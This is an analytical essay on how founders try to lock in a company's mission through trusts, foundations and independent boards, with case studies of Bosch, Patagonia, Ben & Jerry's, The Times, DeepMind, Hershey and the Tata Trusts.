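The foundation spent almost €1.3 billion on its projects in its first 50 years, while Bosch, by stewards.gr's figures, made roughly €4 billion in 2017 alone. The foundation owns almost all of the capital but has no vote on the dividend, so it can only ask if it wants more money for its hospital or schools. Most of the profit stays in the company. Robert Bosch intended this, because a company that funds itself from its own earnings does not need outside investors.

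The 1964 contract does not make Bosch's structure permanent. German law normally lets three-quarters of the votes cast amend a GmbH's articles, so the trust, with 93%, can amend them without the family unless the articles set a higher threshold. Removing the family's own special votes would probably require its consent, but the foundation has no votes to oppose any other change. State authorities do not supervise this kind of foundation, although the tax office can check that it spends its money on charity. The lock at Bosch therefore depends mostly on the trust's members.

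### Who sits in the trust

Bähr and Erker call the trust the real center of power at Bosch and trace it directly to the executors. The executors' job was to interpret the will, and their solution permanently gave the votes to a body descended from their own. The family signed the contract, and other solutions may well have been worse. But the executors ended up with power under rules they wrote themselves, and they and their successors have chosen the new members ever since.

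Bosch does not describe any vote when it announces changes in the trust's membership. Most of the departures it announces come at the end of a member's term. Siegfried Dais, a former member of the board of management, left at the end of 2017 after ten years in the trust, and Stefan Asenkerschbaumer replaced him (Bosch, 2017). Renate Köcher, the head of an opinion research institute, left when her term ended in March 2025, according to Bosch. Her successor, Gerd Chrzanowski, runs the group that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. He and Bosch agreed that he should leave after exactly one year because the two groups' businesses increasingly overlapped, and the head of the supervisory board at the retailer Otto replaced him in April 2026.

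Bosch has not presented any of these departures as a removal. If the other members can expel a colleague who refuses to leave, Bosch's announcements don't indicate how.

The trust's leaders come from inside the company. Hermann Scholl chaired the board of management until 2003 and then the supervisory board. In 2012 he retired from that post and from the trust after 50 years at Bosch, and Franz Fehrenbach, another former chairman of the board of management, succeeded him (Bosch, 2012). Fehrenbach left at the end of 2021 after about 47 years with the company. Bosch's *ロバート・ボッシュ GmbHおよびロバート・ボッシュ工業信託合資会社の人事異動* (2021), the Japanese version of the announcement, names Asenkerschbaumer as his successor in both posts.

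Control of Bosch is therefore roughly circular. The trust elects the shareholders' representatives on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. The chief executive is a member of the trust, and so was his deputy, who succeeded him in 2026. The partner who manages the trust also chairs the supervisory board. When the people at the top retire, colleagues they promoted are likely to replace them.

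Under German law, employees fill half the supervisory board seats in a company with more than 2,000 employees in Germany. They see what the managers propose and can argue against it, but the chairman has a second vote to break a tie, and at Bosch the chairman also runs the trust. The Bosch family has its own votes as well. In 2012 the founder's grandson Christof Bosch sat on the company's supervisory board, in the trust and on the foundation's board of trustees.

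Outsiders tend to have ties to Bosch or similar institutions. Martina Merz, who took Köcher's seat on the supervisory board in 2025, worked at Bosch for about half of her nearly 30 years in the car industry and is a trustee of the Carl Zeiss Foundation.

One argument for choosing guardians this way is that insiders know the company. Armin Steuernagel, a co-founder of the Purpose Foundation, argues in the foundation's book that owners who are distant from a company cannot respond to what happens there. Someone who has worked at Bosch for 30 years knows which divisions are in trouble and which managers exaggerate. Guardians chosen by a court or ministry might be more independent, but they would depend on the company for most of their information.

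The danger is that a closed group protects itself. In July 1996 Hans Merkle, Bosch's honorary chairman and longtime former leader, wrote to the heads of the company and the trust about a magazine article. He worried that Robert Bosch's heirs might raise claims that would "threaten our [corporate] constitution," and saw a comparable risk in a scholarly history of the company. No history based on the company's records appeared during his lifetime, though members of the founder's family had been pressing for one. More than thirty years after the contract, Merkle evidently thought that the structure could not withstand much scrutiny.

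Scholl and Fehrenbach, both insiders, later ended the secrecy by opening the records, and Bähr and Erker were able to read the minutes of the executors' and the trust's meetings. So the circle can correct itself, but outsiders had to wait until it was ready.

### Job cuts under a lock

The latest strain on Bosch has come from the car market, where demand for electric cars has been hard to predict, Chinese competitors have grown stronger, and tariffs have raised costs. In response, Bosch planned to cut 18,500 jobs, according to Transport Topics' *Bosch CEO Stefan Hartung to Step Down July 1*. That is 4% to 5% of the roughly 413,000 people it employed at the end of 2025. The same managers made the largest acquisition in the company's history, a heating and air-conditioning business from Johnson Controls and Hitachi.

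The cuts did not violate the lock. The trust's task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and financial independence, and the founder's will does not promise secure jobs. He himself dismissed some workers in the Great Depression and put others on shorter weeks. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, Bosch tried to keep its workforce intact. An employee who joined Bosch because of its social reputation could fairly say that its conduct has changed. A member of the trust could reply that a company that is not allowed to raise money by selling shares needs good margins more than its competitors do.

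The structure prevented any fund from buying a stake in Bosch during its slump and demanding a breakup, and any competitor from making a hostile bid. It is much harder to say whether the trust accepted fewer or slower cuts than ordinary shareholders would have.

The slump also tested whether a self-selecting group would part with one of its own. In October 2025 Bosch announced that it had extended chief executive Stefan Hartung's contract by five years, which would have kept him in office until 2031. In June 2026 he left with four days' notice. More and Orusov noted in *Bosch names Christian Fischer as CEO in unexpected leadership change* that profits had slumped under him the year before. Hartung also gave up his place in the trust, and Bosch's press release said he was leaving by his own wish, "in close consultation" with the shareholders. Whether he resigned or was forced out, the trust's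 members did not keep him as chief executive merely because he was a colleague, though they did promote another member of the same group to replace him.

### Patagonia

Patagonia separated votes from profits in one step, which had taken the executors of Robert Bosch 22 years. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, owned the company with his wife and their two children. In September 2022, when it was worth about $3 billion, the family gave the voting shares, about 2% of the total, to a new Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which carry no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds land conservation and work on climate change. Every year, Patagonia is to pay Holdfast whatever profit it does not reinvest, which it expected to be around $100 million.

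Chouinard explained in an open letter why the family had not sold the company and given the money away. A new owner might not have kept the company's values or its employees. He thought a stock market listing would have been a disaster because even well-meaning public companies face too much pressure to produce quick gains. The company's chief executive, Ryan Gellert, has called steward-ownership "the future of business," a phrase that the Purpose Foundation's supporters often repeat.

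The trust holds all the votes, so it elects the directors, and nobody can sell the company or rewrite its charter without the trust's consent. The family elects and oversees the trust's leaders and guides Holdfast's giving. Several family members have stayed on the company's board.

Unlike Bosch's guardians, Patagonia's do not yet choose their own successors, because the family chooses them. Votes and money are also less separate than they look. The trust and Holdfast are legally separate, but the same few people have great influence over both. They cannot take the profits for themselves, which is the main thing the arrangement is meant to prevent. But if the trust wanted to spend a good year's profit on new stores and Holdfast wanted it for a forest, the disagreement would be within one family.

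The loudest criticism was about tax. Bloomberg estimated in September 2022 that the Chouinards had avoided more than $700 million in capital gains tax that they would have owed on a sale. If they had left the company to their children, a 40% estate tax on $3 billion would have come to more than $1 billion. Holdfast is a type of nonprofit that may lobby and support political candidates, and gifts to such groups are exempt from gift tax. Critics saw a very rich family keeping control of its company and gaining a large source of money for political causes while paying little tax.

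Defenders replied that the family had not sold the company and had not received $3 billion that could be taxed. Donors get no income tax deduction for gifts to Holdfast's type of nonprofit, and the Chouinards paid about $17.5 million in gift tax on the voting shares they gave to the trust. Giving to an ordinary charitable foundation would have saved them more income tax.

Both sides have a point, because they compare the gift with different things. The Chouinards avoided the tax they would have owed on a sale, but they also gave up the sale price. A gift to an ordinary charity would have earned them a deduction, which they gave up in exchange for political freedom and lasting influence. The deeper objection is that anyone can use the same route, whatever their politics. A year earlier, the manufacturer Barre Seid had given his company, worth about $1.6 billion, to a nonprofit run by the conservative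 activist Leonard Leo. Someone who admires one of these gifts and dislikes the other is probably judging the cause rather than the tax rules.

### What Patagonia has not faced

Patagonia's record so far is short and mostly favorable. The voting shares are still where the family put them, and the money has been distributed as promised, at least in the first years. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Holdfast had given out more than $71 million of Patagonia's earnings.

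Patagonia's employees have had a harder time. In June 2024 the company told about 90 customer service workers in the United States to move near one of several cities or leave, and gave them a few days to decide. Later that year it laid off 41 people, about 1% of its staff. As at Bosch, these decisions didn't break the lock, because the company's stated purpose is to save the planet and the trust exists to protect that purpose. The two cases suggest that a mission lock does little to protect workers unless its text mentions them.

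Nobody with real power has tried to break the arrangement, and nobody has gone to court over it. Patagonia has not needed a rescue from a lender, and the trust has not had to turn down a generous offer in a bad year. When Patagonia announced the gift, it said who would lead the trust but not who its enforcer would be.

Patagonia's founder is also still alive. Chouinard turned 88 in November 2026, and trustees who are unsure what he meant can ask him. At Bosch, the serious quarrels began after the founder died. The executors and the heirs spent more than a decade arguing over his will, which he had deliberately left open, and 54 years after his death Merkle was still afraid of what the heirs might claim.

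## Independent boards inside a company someone else owns: Ben & Jerry's, The Times and DeepMind

At Bosch and Patagonia, the mission's guardians hold the votes. Founders who sell the whole company give the votes to the buyer, and to protect the mission they can usually get at most a promise to leave some subject, such as a brand's politics or a newspaper's opinions, to a separate board. The buyer still collects the profits, appoints the managers, sets the budget and decides how much information the board gets.

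Buyers may agree to an independent board because the founders won't sell otherwise, because a government insists, or because the mission is part of what makes the company worth buying. But the founders can bargain only until the sale closes. The promise then protects the mission only as far as someone can enforce it.

Promises in a merger agreement are hard to enforce after the deal closes. The agreement is a contract between the buyer and the company, which the buyer then owns. Unless the contract lets somebody else sue, only the company can sue the buyer for breaking a promise, and the buyer appoints the company's managers.

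### What Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

In April 2000 Unilever agreed to buy Ben & Jerry's for $326 million, or $43.60 a share, as Clark (2000) reported in *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact*. A recital in the contract describes Unilever's American subsidiary as "uniquely positioned to further the Company's three-part mission." Co-founder Ben Cohen later filed the contract in court with the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022).

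The merger agreement, filed as *Exhibit (2)(b)*, created a board of 11: seven independent directors, two directors named by an investment firm, one named by Unilever, and the chief executive. The independent directors nominated their own successors, and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. On paper, they were a self-selecting group much like the trust at Bosch.

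The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from going ahead with a new product, a change in standards, a piece of marketing or a trademark license if a majority reasonably judged that this would damage the brand. It had no such veto over the social mission, where it was to work with the chief executive.

Unilever kept the remaining powers, including the final say on the annual business plan. It could also appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but first had to consult a committee of the board in good faith. The company had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, adjusted for inflation and sales, and the board decided how to divide the money. After ten years, however, Unilever could end the payments if it no longer found the work of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, reasonably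 acceptable. The foundation's trustees also had to avoid disparaging the company.

The contract's list of outsiders who could enforce it turned out to matter most. Two named people, acting together, could sue over promises such as staying in Vermont for five years and keeping the company's living wage, and Unilever would pay their legal fees. The drafters plainly knew how to appoint an enforcer but did not appoint one for the section on the board's powers.

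This hardly mattered for two decades. In their June 2026 brief, Ben & Jerry's' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the independent directors credit the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory, resisting cheaper ingredients and keeping out genetically modified ones. The foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years. This is one side's account, but it fits Cohen's view that the deal worked for about 20 years. The brief also quotes Ronald Soiefer, a Unilever lawyer who worked on the deal: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

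### Ice cream in the West Bank

In July 2020 the board voted to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. The vote was unanimous and included Unilever's appointee, according to Ben & Jerry's *First Amended Complaint* (2025). When Ben & Jerry's announced the decision a year later, Unilever publicly acknowledged the board's right to make it. Several American states then pulled pension money out of Unilever, citing laws against boycotting Israel.

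In June 2022 Unilever sold the rights to Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the occupied territories to a local distributor that would keep selling in the settlements. Ben & Jerry's directors say Unilever never consulted them. They sued within days, and in August a federal judge declined to block the sale. The board could veto licensing by the chief executive, but the parent company made this sale.

The two sides settled in December 2022. According to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*, the ice cream stayed on sale across Israel and the West Bank, so the board lost the point it had sued over. Unilever again promised to respect the board's primary responsibility, and agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair would choose in consultation with Unilever. A later amendment added $20 million over ten years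 for Canaan Fair Trade, which works with Palestinian farmers.

### Blocked statements and a new chief executive

The renewed promise lasted about a year. In December 2023 the board and the company's managers wanted to call for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. According to the Ben & Jerry's complaint, Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they issued the statement. The complaint also alleges that Unilever blocked three more statements in 2024, on safe passage for refugees, student protesters' rights, and American military aid to Israel. It further alleges that in January 2025 Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, stopped an Inauguration Day post because it named Donald Trump.

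Unilever denies that it censored Ben & Jerry's. The complaint reproduces ter Kulve's objection that the refugee statement coincided with an Iranian missile attack on Israel and would add to a persistent perception of antisemitism. The directors answered that Unilever had openly condemned Russia's war in Ukraine, and that Ben & Jerry's had sold a flavor called Pecan Resist to protest Trump's first administration.

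The merger agreement partly supports each side. The board's "primary responsibility" for the mission would seem to mean little if the parent could forbid any statement about it. But the board's one explicit veto lets it stop marketing but does not let it order a statement published. The directors rely partly on the 2022 settlement, which they read as confirming their authority over public statements about the mission.

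The directors sued again in November 2024. The following March, Unilever told them that it would replace the chief executive, David Stever. According to Fox Business' *Ben & Jerry's cries foul as parent company fires CEO*, the board claimed he was being removed for his commitment to the social mission. In its brief, the board also said that he was faulted in his performance review for giving in to the board, and that Unilever allowed four days for the consultation the contract required. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily.

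Whoever is right about Stever, a chief executive in his position answers to both the independent board and the parent company, but only the parent can fire him. The independent directors could not publish anything without him. Jerry Greenfield, the other founder, resigned in September 2025 after 47 years, saying that the independence on which the sale was based was gone.

### Magnum and the new rules

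Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as the Amsterdam-listed Magnum Ice Cream Company, which ter Kulve runs. The directors say Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's unusual governance would not change.

Within about ten days, Magnum introduced new eligibility rules for the board, including a code of conduct that directors had to sign and a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. The 2000 agreement had barred only people who had obstructed or publicly disparaged the takeover. The new rules disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, at once and two others by the end of the year. Six of the eight members were gone by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Magnum also refused to seat the independent directors' nominee, a former head of Ben & Jerry's social mission work.

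Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws, the internal rules that a sole shareholder can normally rewrite, without amending the merger agreement. It treated the directors as disqualified, so by its account it removed nobody. In ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, Magnum says the changes fit both the agreement and its standard governance. The directors say this amounted to removal, and point out that most of those who lost their seats had served less than nine years.

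The foundation also came under pressure. According to its *BJF Letter Motion Requesting Intervention* (2025), this began in April 2025, when the ice cream division's finance chief demanded an audit before deciding whether to keep funding it. The directors say the audit found no wrongdoing and that Magnum then set new conditions, including limits on trustees' criticism of the company. When the foundation warned in July 2026 that it might have to stop work, Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

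In a September 2026 court filing, however, Magnum accuses Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behavior, of appointing friends to the board, and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers call the accusations a campaign of intimidation over her support for Palestinian rights, and say Unilever executives had earlier dismissed the same allegations as slander. She is suing for defamation. No court has ruled on the allegations. If even some are true, the board had gone wrong in the way that groups that choose their own members can.

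### Who may sue for Ben & Jerry's

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed seven of the suit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The independent directors had argued that a board with primary responsibility for the mission must be able to sue on the company's behalf when the owner attacks that mission. Otherwise, they said, only the owner or the chief executive it appoints could sue, and the board's rights would be meaningless.

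Judge Castel's opinion, which Inklebarger (2026) quotes in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, accepts that the board's authority is "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue. But it holds that the board's powers are "limited and outlined exhaustively" and do not include suing on the company's behalf. The ruling follows the text closely, and a buyer could reasonably say that it had paid for exactly those terms. The directors' objection is still accurate, because they are responsible for the mission but have no way to make the owner respect it.

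A small part of the case survives. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the directors may sue in their own right over missed payments under the settlement and may challenge the new eligibility rules. Magnum replaces Unilever as the main defendant.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their long experience in civil rights, economic equity and free speech, so their backgrounds suit the board's social mission. The company also signaled that it would replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen says the appointments were improper, while a company spokesperson says they followed the merger agreement. Even directors with excellent records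 will know how their predecessors lost their seats, which may make them less willing to oppose Magnum.

As of December 1, 2026, the suits continue, and the foundation says it will close by the end of the year because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum calls that a "mischaracterization" (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*). Sales have grown 9% this year.

The text of the 2000 agreement still stands, so the break is mostly in practice. The company's conduct has changed more on some subjects than others. It still supports refugees in Britain, and its chief executive, Jochanan Senf, commented publicly on democracy before the midterm elections. Magnum insists in The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026) that the brand remains a "bold voice for social justice." Cohen's test is whether the company will still take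 stands "that not everybody agrees with," and on Gaza and Trump the owner appears to have decided it will not.

### The Times

Criminal law backed Rupert Murdoch's promises about The Times. In 1981 his company, News International, bought The Times and The Sunday Times from the Thomson group. It already owned two of Britain's biggest popular papers, The Sun and the News of the World. A large newspaper takeover needed a minister's consent, usually after an inquiry by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission. John Biffen, the trade secretary, waived the inquiry on the ground that the papers were losing money and needed a quick sale, but attached conditions to his consent.

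Murdoch agreed to keep the two papers separate and to leave their content and political line to their editors. Only the editors could give instructions to journalists. He could not appoint or dismiss an editor without majority approval from the independent national directors, a small group on the board of the papers' publisher. These directors also had to approve new members of their group. Breaking the conditions was an offense that could lead to prison.

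Harold Evans, who had made his name at The Sunday Times, became editor of The Times that spring and resigned about a year later, in March 1982. In his memoir *Good Times, Bad Times*, he describes steady pressure over the paper's politics and says Murdoch never gave him a proper budget, which left him asking for permission to spend. Murdoch disputed his account. A group of the paper's journalists had called for Evans to go. He at first refused to leave, but because he then resigned, the independent directors never had to vote on dismissing him.

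The independent directors of The Times could stop Murdoch from firing an editor and could reject his candidate for the job. They had no power over money, could not install an editor of their own, and could not stop him from making an editor's job unbearable. In December 2012 James Harding stepped down as editor after learning that the owner wanted to replace him. The directors withheld approval from Murdoch's choice, John Witherow, partly because they were concerned that the company meant to merge The Times with The Sunday Times. Witherow ran The Times as acting editor for about nine months until the directors gave in.

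The British government was responsible for enforcing the undertakings, and its ministers had reasons to stay on good terms with Murdoch, who also owned The Sun. He had lunched privately with Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, three weeks before Biffen's decision, and the meeting stayed secret until 2012. No minister ever prosecuted him over the undertakings.

Still, the promises had some effect. In early 1982 it came out that Murdoch had moved ownership of the two papers' titles out of the company that the independent directors sat on, which would have let him keep the names if that company had gone into liquidation. He had to move them back. In 2007 he told a House of Lords committee that he decided The Sun's line on major questions, but that the law prevented him from instructing the editors of The Times and The Sunday Times. In the 2016 referendum The Times backed staying in the European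 Union while The Sun backed leaving. Each position suited the paper's readers, so the undertakings may not fully explain the split, but it probably would not have happened if Murdoch had ignored them entirely.

In 2019 the government allowed the two papers to share journalists. News UK, as the company was by then called, later asked to be released from the undertakings altogether, arguing that online competition had transformed the market. Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, agreed in February 2022, and her approval ended them after 41 years.

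### DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly secured a ban on military use of their technology and a promise that an ethics board would oversee it. Unlike Murdoch's undertakings, these terms were not public.

Google never published the ethics board's members or any decision it made. According to later press accounts, the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. A few months later, Musk co-founded OpenAI, a rival laboratory under nonprofit control. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a confidential agreement went much further than the public promise, giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most mental tasks) that DeepMind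 built. Nobody outside the two companies could check the terms or hold Google to them.

DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a firmer arrangement. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they wanted a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's staff learned this in April 2021. Oversight of the laboratory's ethics went to a body made up mostly of senior Google executives.

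Google had little reason to agree. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. Nearly all of DeepMind's revenue came from its parent's other businesses. The founders could threaten to leave, but they could not take the computers or the research with them. The ethics board had no budget, no known right to information and no standing in court. Even a better-equipped board would probably have failed, because DeepMind depended on Google's money.

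The closest DeepMind came to a working independent board was a more limited panel of outsiders, which it appointed in 2016 to review its work with British hospitals. The panel published critical annual reports, and in the 2018 report it warned about the market power the company might acquire. That November Google announced that it would take over the health team, and the panel was disbanded.

After the 2014 sale, DeepMind kept its own leadership and a good deal of research freedom for nine years, until Google merged it with another of its AI groups in 2023. Whether the ban on military use still binds Google is not public. In February 2025 Google dropped a separate 2018 public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new policy.

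## When guardians want out: Hershey, Tata and the right to sue

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's wanted to defend the mission but had too little power. The guardians of a trust or foundation that holds a company's votes have that power, but sometimes they want to give the mission up. Such a body has no owner or named beneficiary who could sue, so its guardians face no legal challenge unless the law gives someone else standing, the right to bring a case.

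An English court faced this problem in 1804. A woman had left her estate to the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he approved, and her relatives objected. Sir William Grant held the trust void because "there must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." Charitable trusts were exempt from this rule because the attorney general could sue on the public's behalf. But benevolence and liberality covered more than charity, so nobody could enforce the bishop's trust.

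### Who may go to court

In the United States, the state attorney general enforces charitable trusts, and a trustee can sue the other trustees. Donors traditionally lost the right to sue once they made the gift, though the model Uniform Trust Code now gives it to them. Anyone else has to show a "special interest," which usually means belonging to a small group that the breach harms directly. Judges keep this group small so that charities do not spend their donations on lawsuits. As a result, a breach often goes unchallenged if the attorney general ignores it.

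In some places, people with an interest in a charity can sue if a regulator agrees. The Maharashtra Public Trusts Act, which governs charities in Mumbai, requires them to apply to the state's Charity Commissioner, who has six months to decide whether they have a plausible case. They can appeal a refusal, according to Business Standard's *Maharashtra Public Trusts Act enters Tata Trusts versus Tata Sons battle* (2026). England has a similar system.

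Donors, employees and the people a German foundation supports can normally only write to the state authority, which decides whether to act. If the post of enforcer of a purpose trust becomes vacant, somebody has to notice and ask a court to fill it. If an enforcer with the exclusive right to sue chooses not to, nobody else can defend the mission in court.

### The Hershey sale of 2002

Milton Hershey made a fortune in milk chocolate and built a town around his factory in Derry Township, Pennsylvania. He and his wife, Catherine, had no children, and in 1909 they created a trust to run a school for orphan boys. In 1918 he gave the trust his shares in the chocolate company. The trustee is the Hershey Trust Company, which the trust itself owns.

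By 2002 the trust held about 31% of the company's shares but 77% of the votes, because most of its shares carried ten votes each. More than half of its assets, which exceeded $5 billion, were in this one stock. Trustees are supposed to diversify, and the attorney general's office had reportedly encouraged them to do so a few months earlier. Hershey's managers reportedly offered to buy back part of the stake, but the trustees preferred to sell the whole company because buyers pay extra for control.

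*The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on July 25, 2002, and the shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. The company employed about 6,000 people in the area, and "Derail the Sale" signs went up around town. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, was also the Republican candidate for governor that November. In August he asked the Orphans' Court, the part of the county court that deals with trusts and estates, to stop the trustees from selling without the court's approval. Judge Warren Morgan issued a preliminary injunction on September 4, and an appeals court upheld it later that month.

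Meanwhile, the chewing gum company Wrigley had bid $12.5 billion, or $89 a share, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes had together bid $10.5 billion. On September 17 the trust's 17 board members voted 10 to 7 to reject the bids and end the sale. The share price fell back to about $65.

Fisher lost the election, but the legislature passed an act that November that made a repeat much harder. Trustees of a charity who want to sell control of a listed company must notify the attorney general, who can take them to the Orphans' Court. The trustees must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the sale is needed to keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss to the trust, or to protect its charitable purpose. Trustees must also consider the company's importance to the community when they make investment decisions.

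### The founder's purpose or the town's jobs

The text of Hershey's trust did not change in 2002, and the trust kept control of the company. Fisher's supporters say he saved what Milton Hershey had built, a school, factory and town in one place that depended on each other. A sale could not have been undone, but a court could still approve one later if it turned out to be wise. On this view, the public enforcer did its job when the guardians failed.

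The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff disagree. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), they separated the effect of the sale news on Hershey's share price from general market movements. The announcement of the sale raised the price by more than 25%, and its cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They estimate that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million and shareholders as a whole about $2.7 billion.

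Klick and Sitkoff make the stronger argument about the trust's purpose. Its stated purpose was a school, and the deed did not require the trustees to keep the company. Milton Hershey negotiated a merger with Kraft and Colgate-Palmolive in 1929, which fell through after the stock market crash. He cared about the town, but he did not make protecting its jobs a purpose of the trust. Fisher had also taken the question of the children's interests to court when he needed votes, which the townspeople could give him and the children could not.

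The cost to the school looks smaller in hindsight. Hershey split its shares two for one in 2004, so Wrigley's $89 offer is equivalent to $44.50 per new share. Leaving dividends aside, $44.50 invested in the S&P 500 in September 2002 would have grown to about $107 by the end of June 2016, when Hershey's shares were trading at about $97. The trust did only about a tenth worse, but it bore far more risk, because a few bad years at one chocolate company could have emptied the school.

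In June 2016 Mondelez offered about $107 a share, or $23 billion, for Hershey. It reportedly promised to protect jobs and take the Hershey name. Hershey's board rejected the bid unanimously, and Mondelez gave up in August after Hershey reportedly refused to discuss anything below $125. If that report is right, the people in charge were open to selling for a high enough price, even with the 2002 act in force.

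The attorney general's office had been investigating the trust, which then had about 81% of the votes, over its board members' pay, spending and conflicts of interest. At the end of July, while Mondelez was still interested, the office and the trust agreed on a ten-year limit on board service, a cap on pay and the departure of several longtime members. The agreement dealt with real abuses, but an elected official's staff had negotiated over who would sit on the board while that board had a takeover bid to consider.

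In 2002, before the sale became a scandal, the attorney general's office signed an agreement with the trust on conflicts of interest, after complaints from the school's alumni association. In 2003 it replaced the agreement with a looser one, and the association sued to restore the original terms. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled in December 2006 that the association had no standing, because its members' loyalty to the school did not give them a legal interest beyond that of the general public. That left the attorney general's office, which had weakened the agreement, as the only party that could challenge the change.

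### Tata after Ratan Tata

Tata Sons is the holding company of India's Tata group, whose businesses include steel, cars and software. The sons of the group's founder left their shares to charity, and charities known as the Tata Trusts now own 66% of the company. The two largest are the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and the Sir Ratan Tata Trust. The company's articles let the trusts name a third of the directors as long as they own at least 40% of it, and major decisions need approval from a majority of these nominees, according to Joshi's *No relief for Tata Trusts* (2026). The trusts can therefore block major decisions without managing the company.

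Ratan Tata, who chaired the trusts and had led the group for two decades, died in October 2024, and his half-brother Noel succeeded him as chairman of the trusts. Within days the trustees adopted a protocol under which their nominees on the Tata Sons board had to vote as the trustees advised or risk losing their seats. Business Standard's *Tata row* (2026) reports that Rohinton Nariman, a former Supreme Court judge whom the trusts consulted, found the protocol contrary to law because a director has to use independent judgment. Any guardian that works through a company's board can choose the directors but generally cannot tell them how to vote.

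The trustees split in September 2025, when four of them refused to renew the nomination of Vijay Singh, a former defense secretary, to the Tata Sons board. Noel Tata and Venu Srinivasan, an industrialist, supported him. In October leaders of the trusts and the company met the home minister, Amit Shah, and the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, who reportedly urged them to settle the dispute. Neither minister had a formal say in the trusts, but few Indian companies can ignore such a request. Later that month three trustees blocked the reappointment of Mehli Mistry, one of the four who had opposed Singh.

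India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), requires large financial companies to list on the stock market. In March 2024, Tata Sons asked to give up the license that put it in this group, and the RBI refused 30 months later. Kochuveedan's *Tata Trusts may challenge RBI listing directive* (2026) describes the RBI's directive of September 11, 2026, as an order to go public immediately. Trustees of the Dorabji trust say the RBI only asked the group to find a lawful course, according to Business Standard's *RBI told Tata Sons to find lawful course, not to list* (2026).

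Noel Tata wants Tata Sons to stay private. Srinivasan prefers a listing, which he thinks would improve governance and make it easier to raise money. Singh, whom Srinivasan defended in 2025, has sided with him. Darius Khambata, a lawyer who voted against Singh that year, has publicly criticized how Srinivasan and Singh dealt with the Reserve Bank, according to Business Standard's *Tata Sons listing* (2026).

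### A new rule on who may be a trustee

In September 2025 Maharashtra capped lifetime trustees at a quarter of a public trust's board. Kochuveedan counted three lifetime trustees, including Noel Tata, on the Ratan trust's board of six, where the cap allows only one. In May 2026, after an advocate complained, the Charity Commissioner barred the trust from holding board meetings.

The Ratan trust owns 23.57% of Tata Sons. Some trustees asked the Commissioner to release the trust once for the company's annual general meeting on August 18, because the meeting might not have a quorum without it. Business Standard's *Tata Trusts to Charity Commissioner* (2026) says they also pointed to ₹4 billion of proposed grants. The meeting did not take place, which delayed the reelection of the company's chairman, N. Chandrasekaran, as a director. Tata Sons has until the end of the year to hold the meeting.

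By changing who could serve as a trustee, the state had stopped the second-largest owner of one of India's biggest companies from making decisions, without altering the trust's deed or taking any of its shares. The rule covers every public trust in Maharashtra, and there is no sign that its drafters were aiming at Tata. It has a sensible purpose, since trustees who stay for life can become complacent or treat a charity as their own. Pennsylvania's attorney general wanted something similar at Hershey.

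The effect of such a rule depends largely on how it treats people already in office. The Hershey agreement phased out the longest-serving members, so the board could keep working. At Ben & Jerry's, Magnum counted years already served and disqualified the chair immediately. Noel Tata and the two other lifetime trustees of the Ratan trust took their seats years before Maharashtra changed its law, and the trusts say the Commissioner is applying it retroactively. Even if the Commissioner is right about the law, a regulator could give a trust time to fill its board properly while its other trustees continue to act.

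### The split vote

On September 16, 2026, the Dorabji trust sent Srinivasan a resolution that sought to keep him out of the next day's discussions at Tata Sons. Noel Tata had approved it, and with Srinivasan absent, he could have blocked any Tata Sons resolution alone. Srinivasan ignored the trust's resolution and voted to give Chandrasekaran a third term as chairman, while Noel Tata voted against. The acting chair, Harish Manwani, used a casting vote to approve the appointment.

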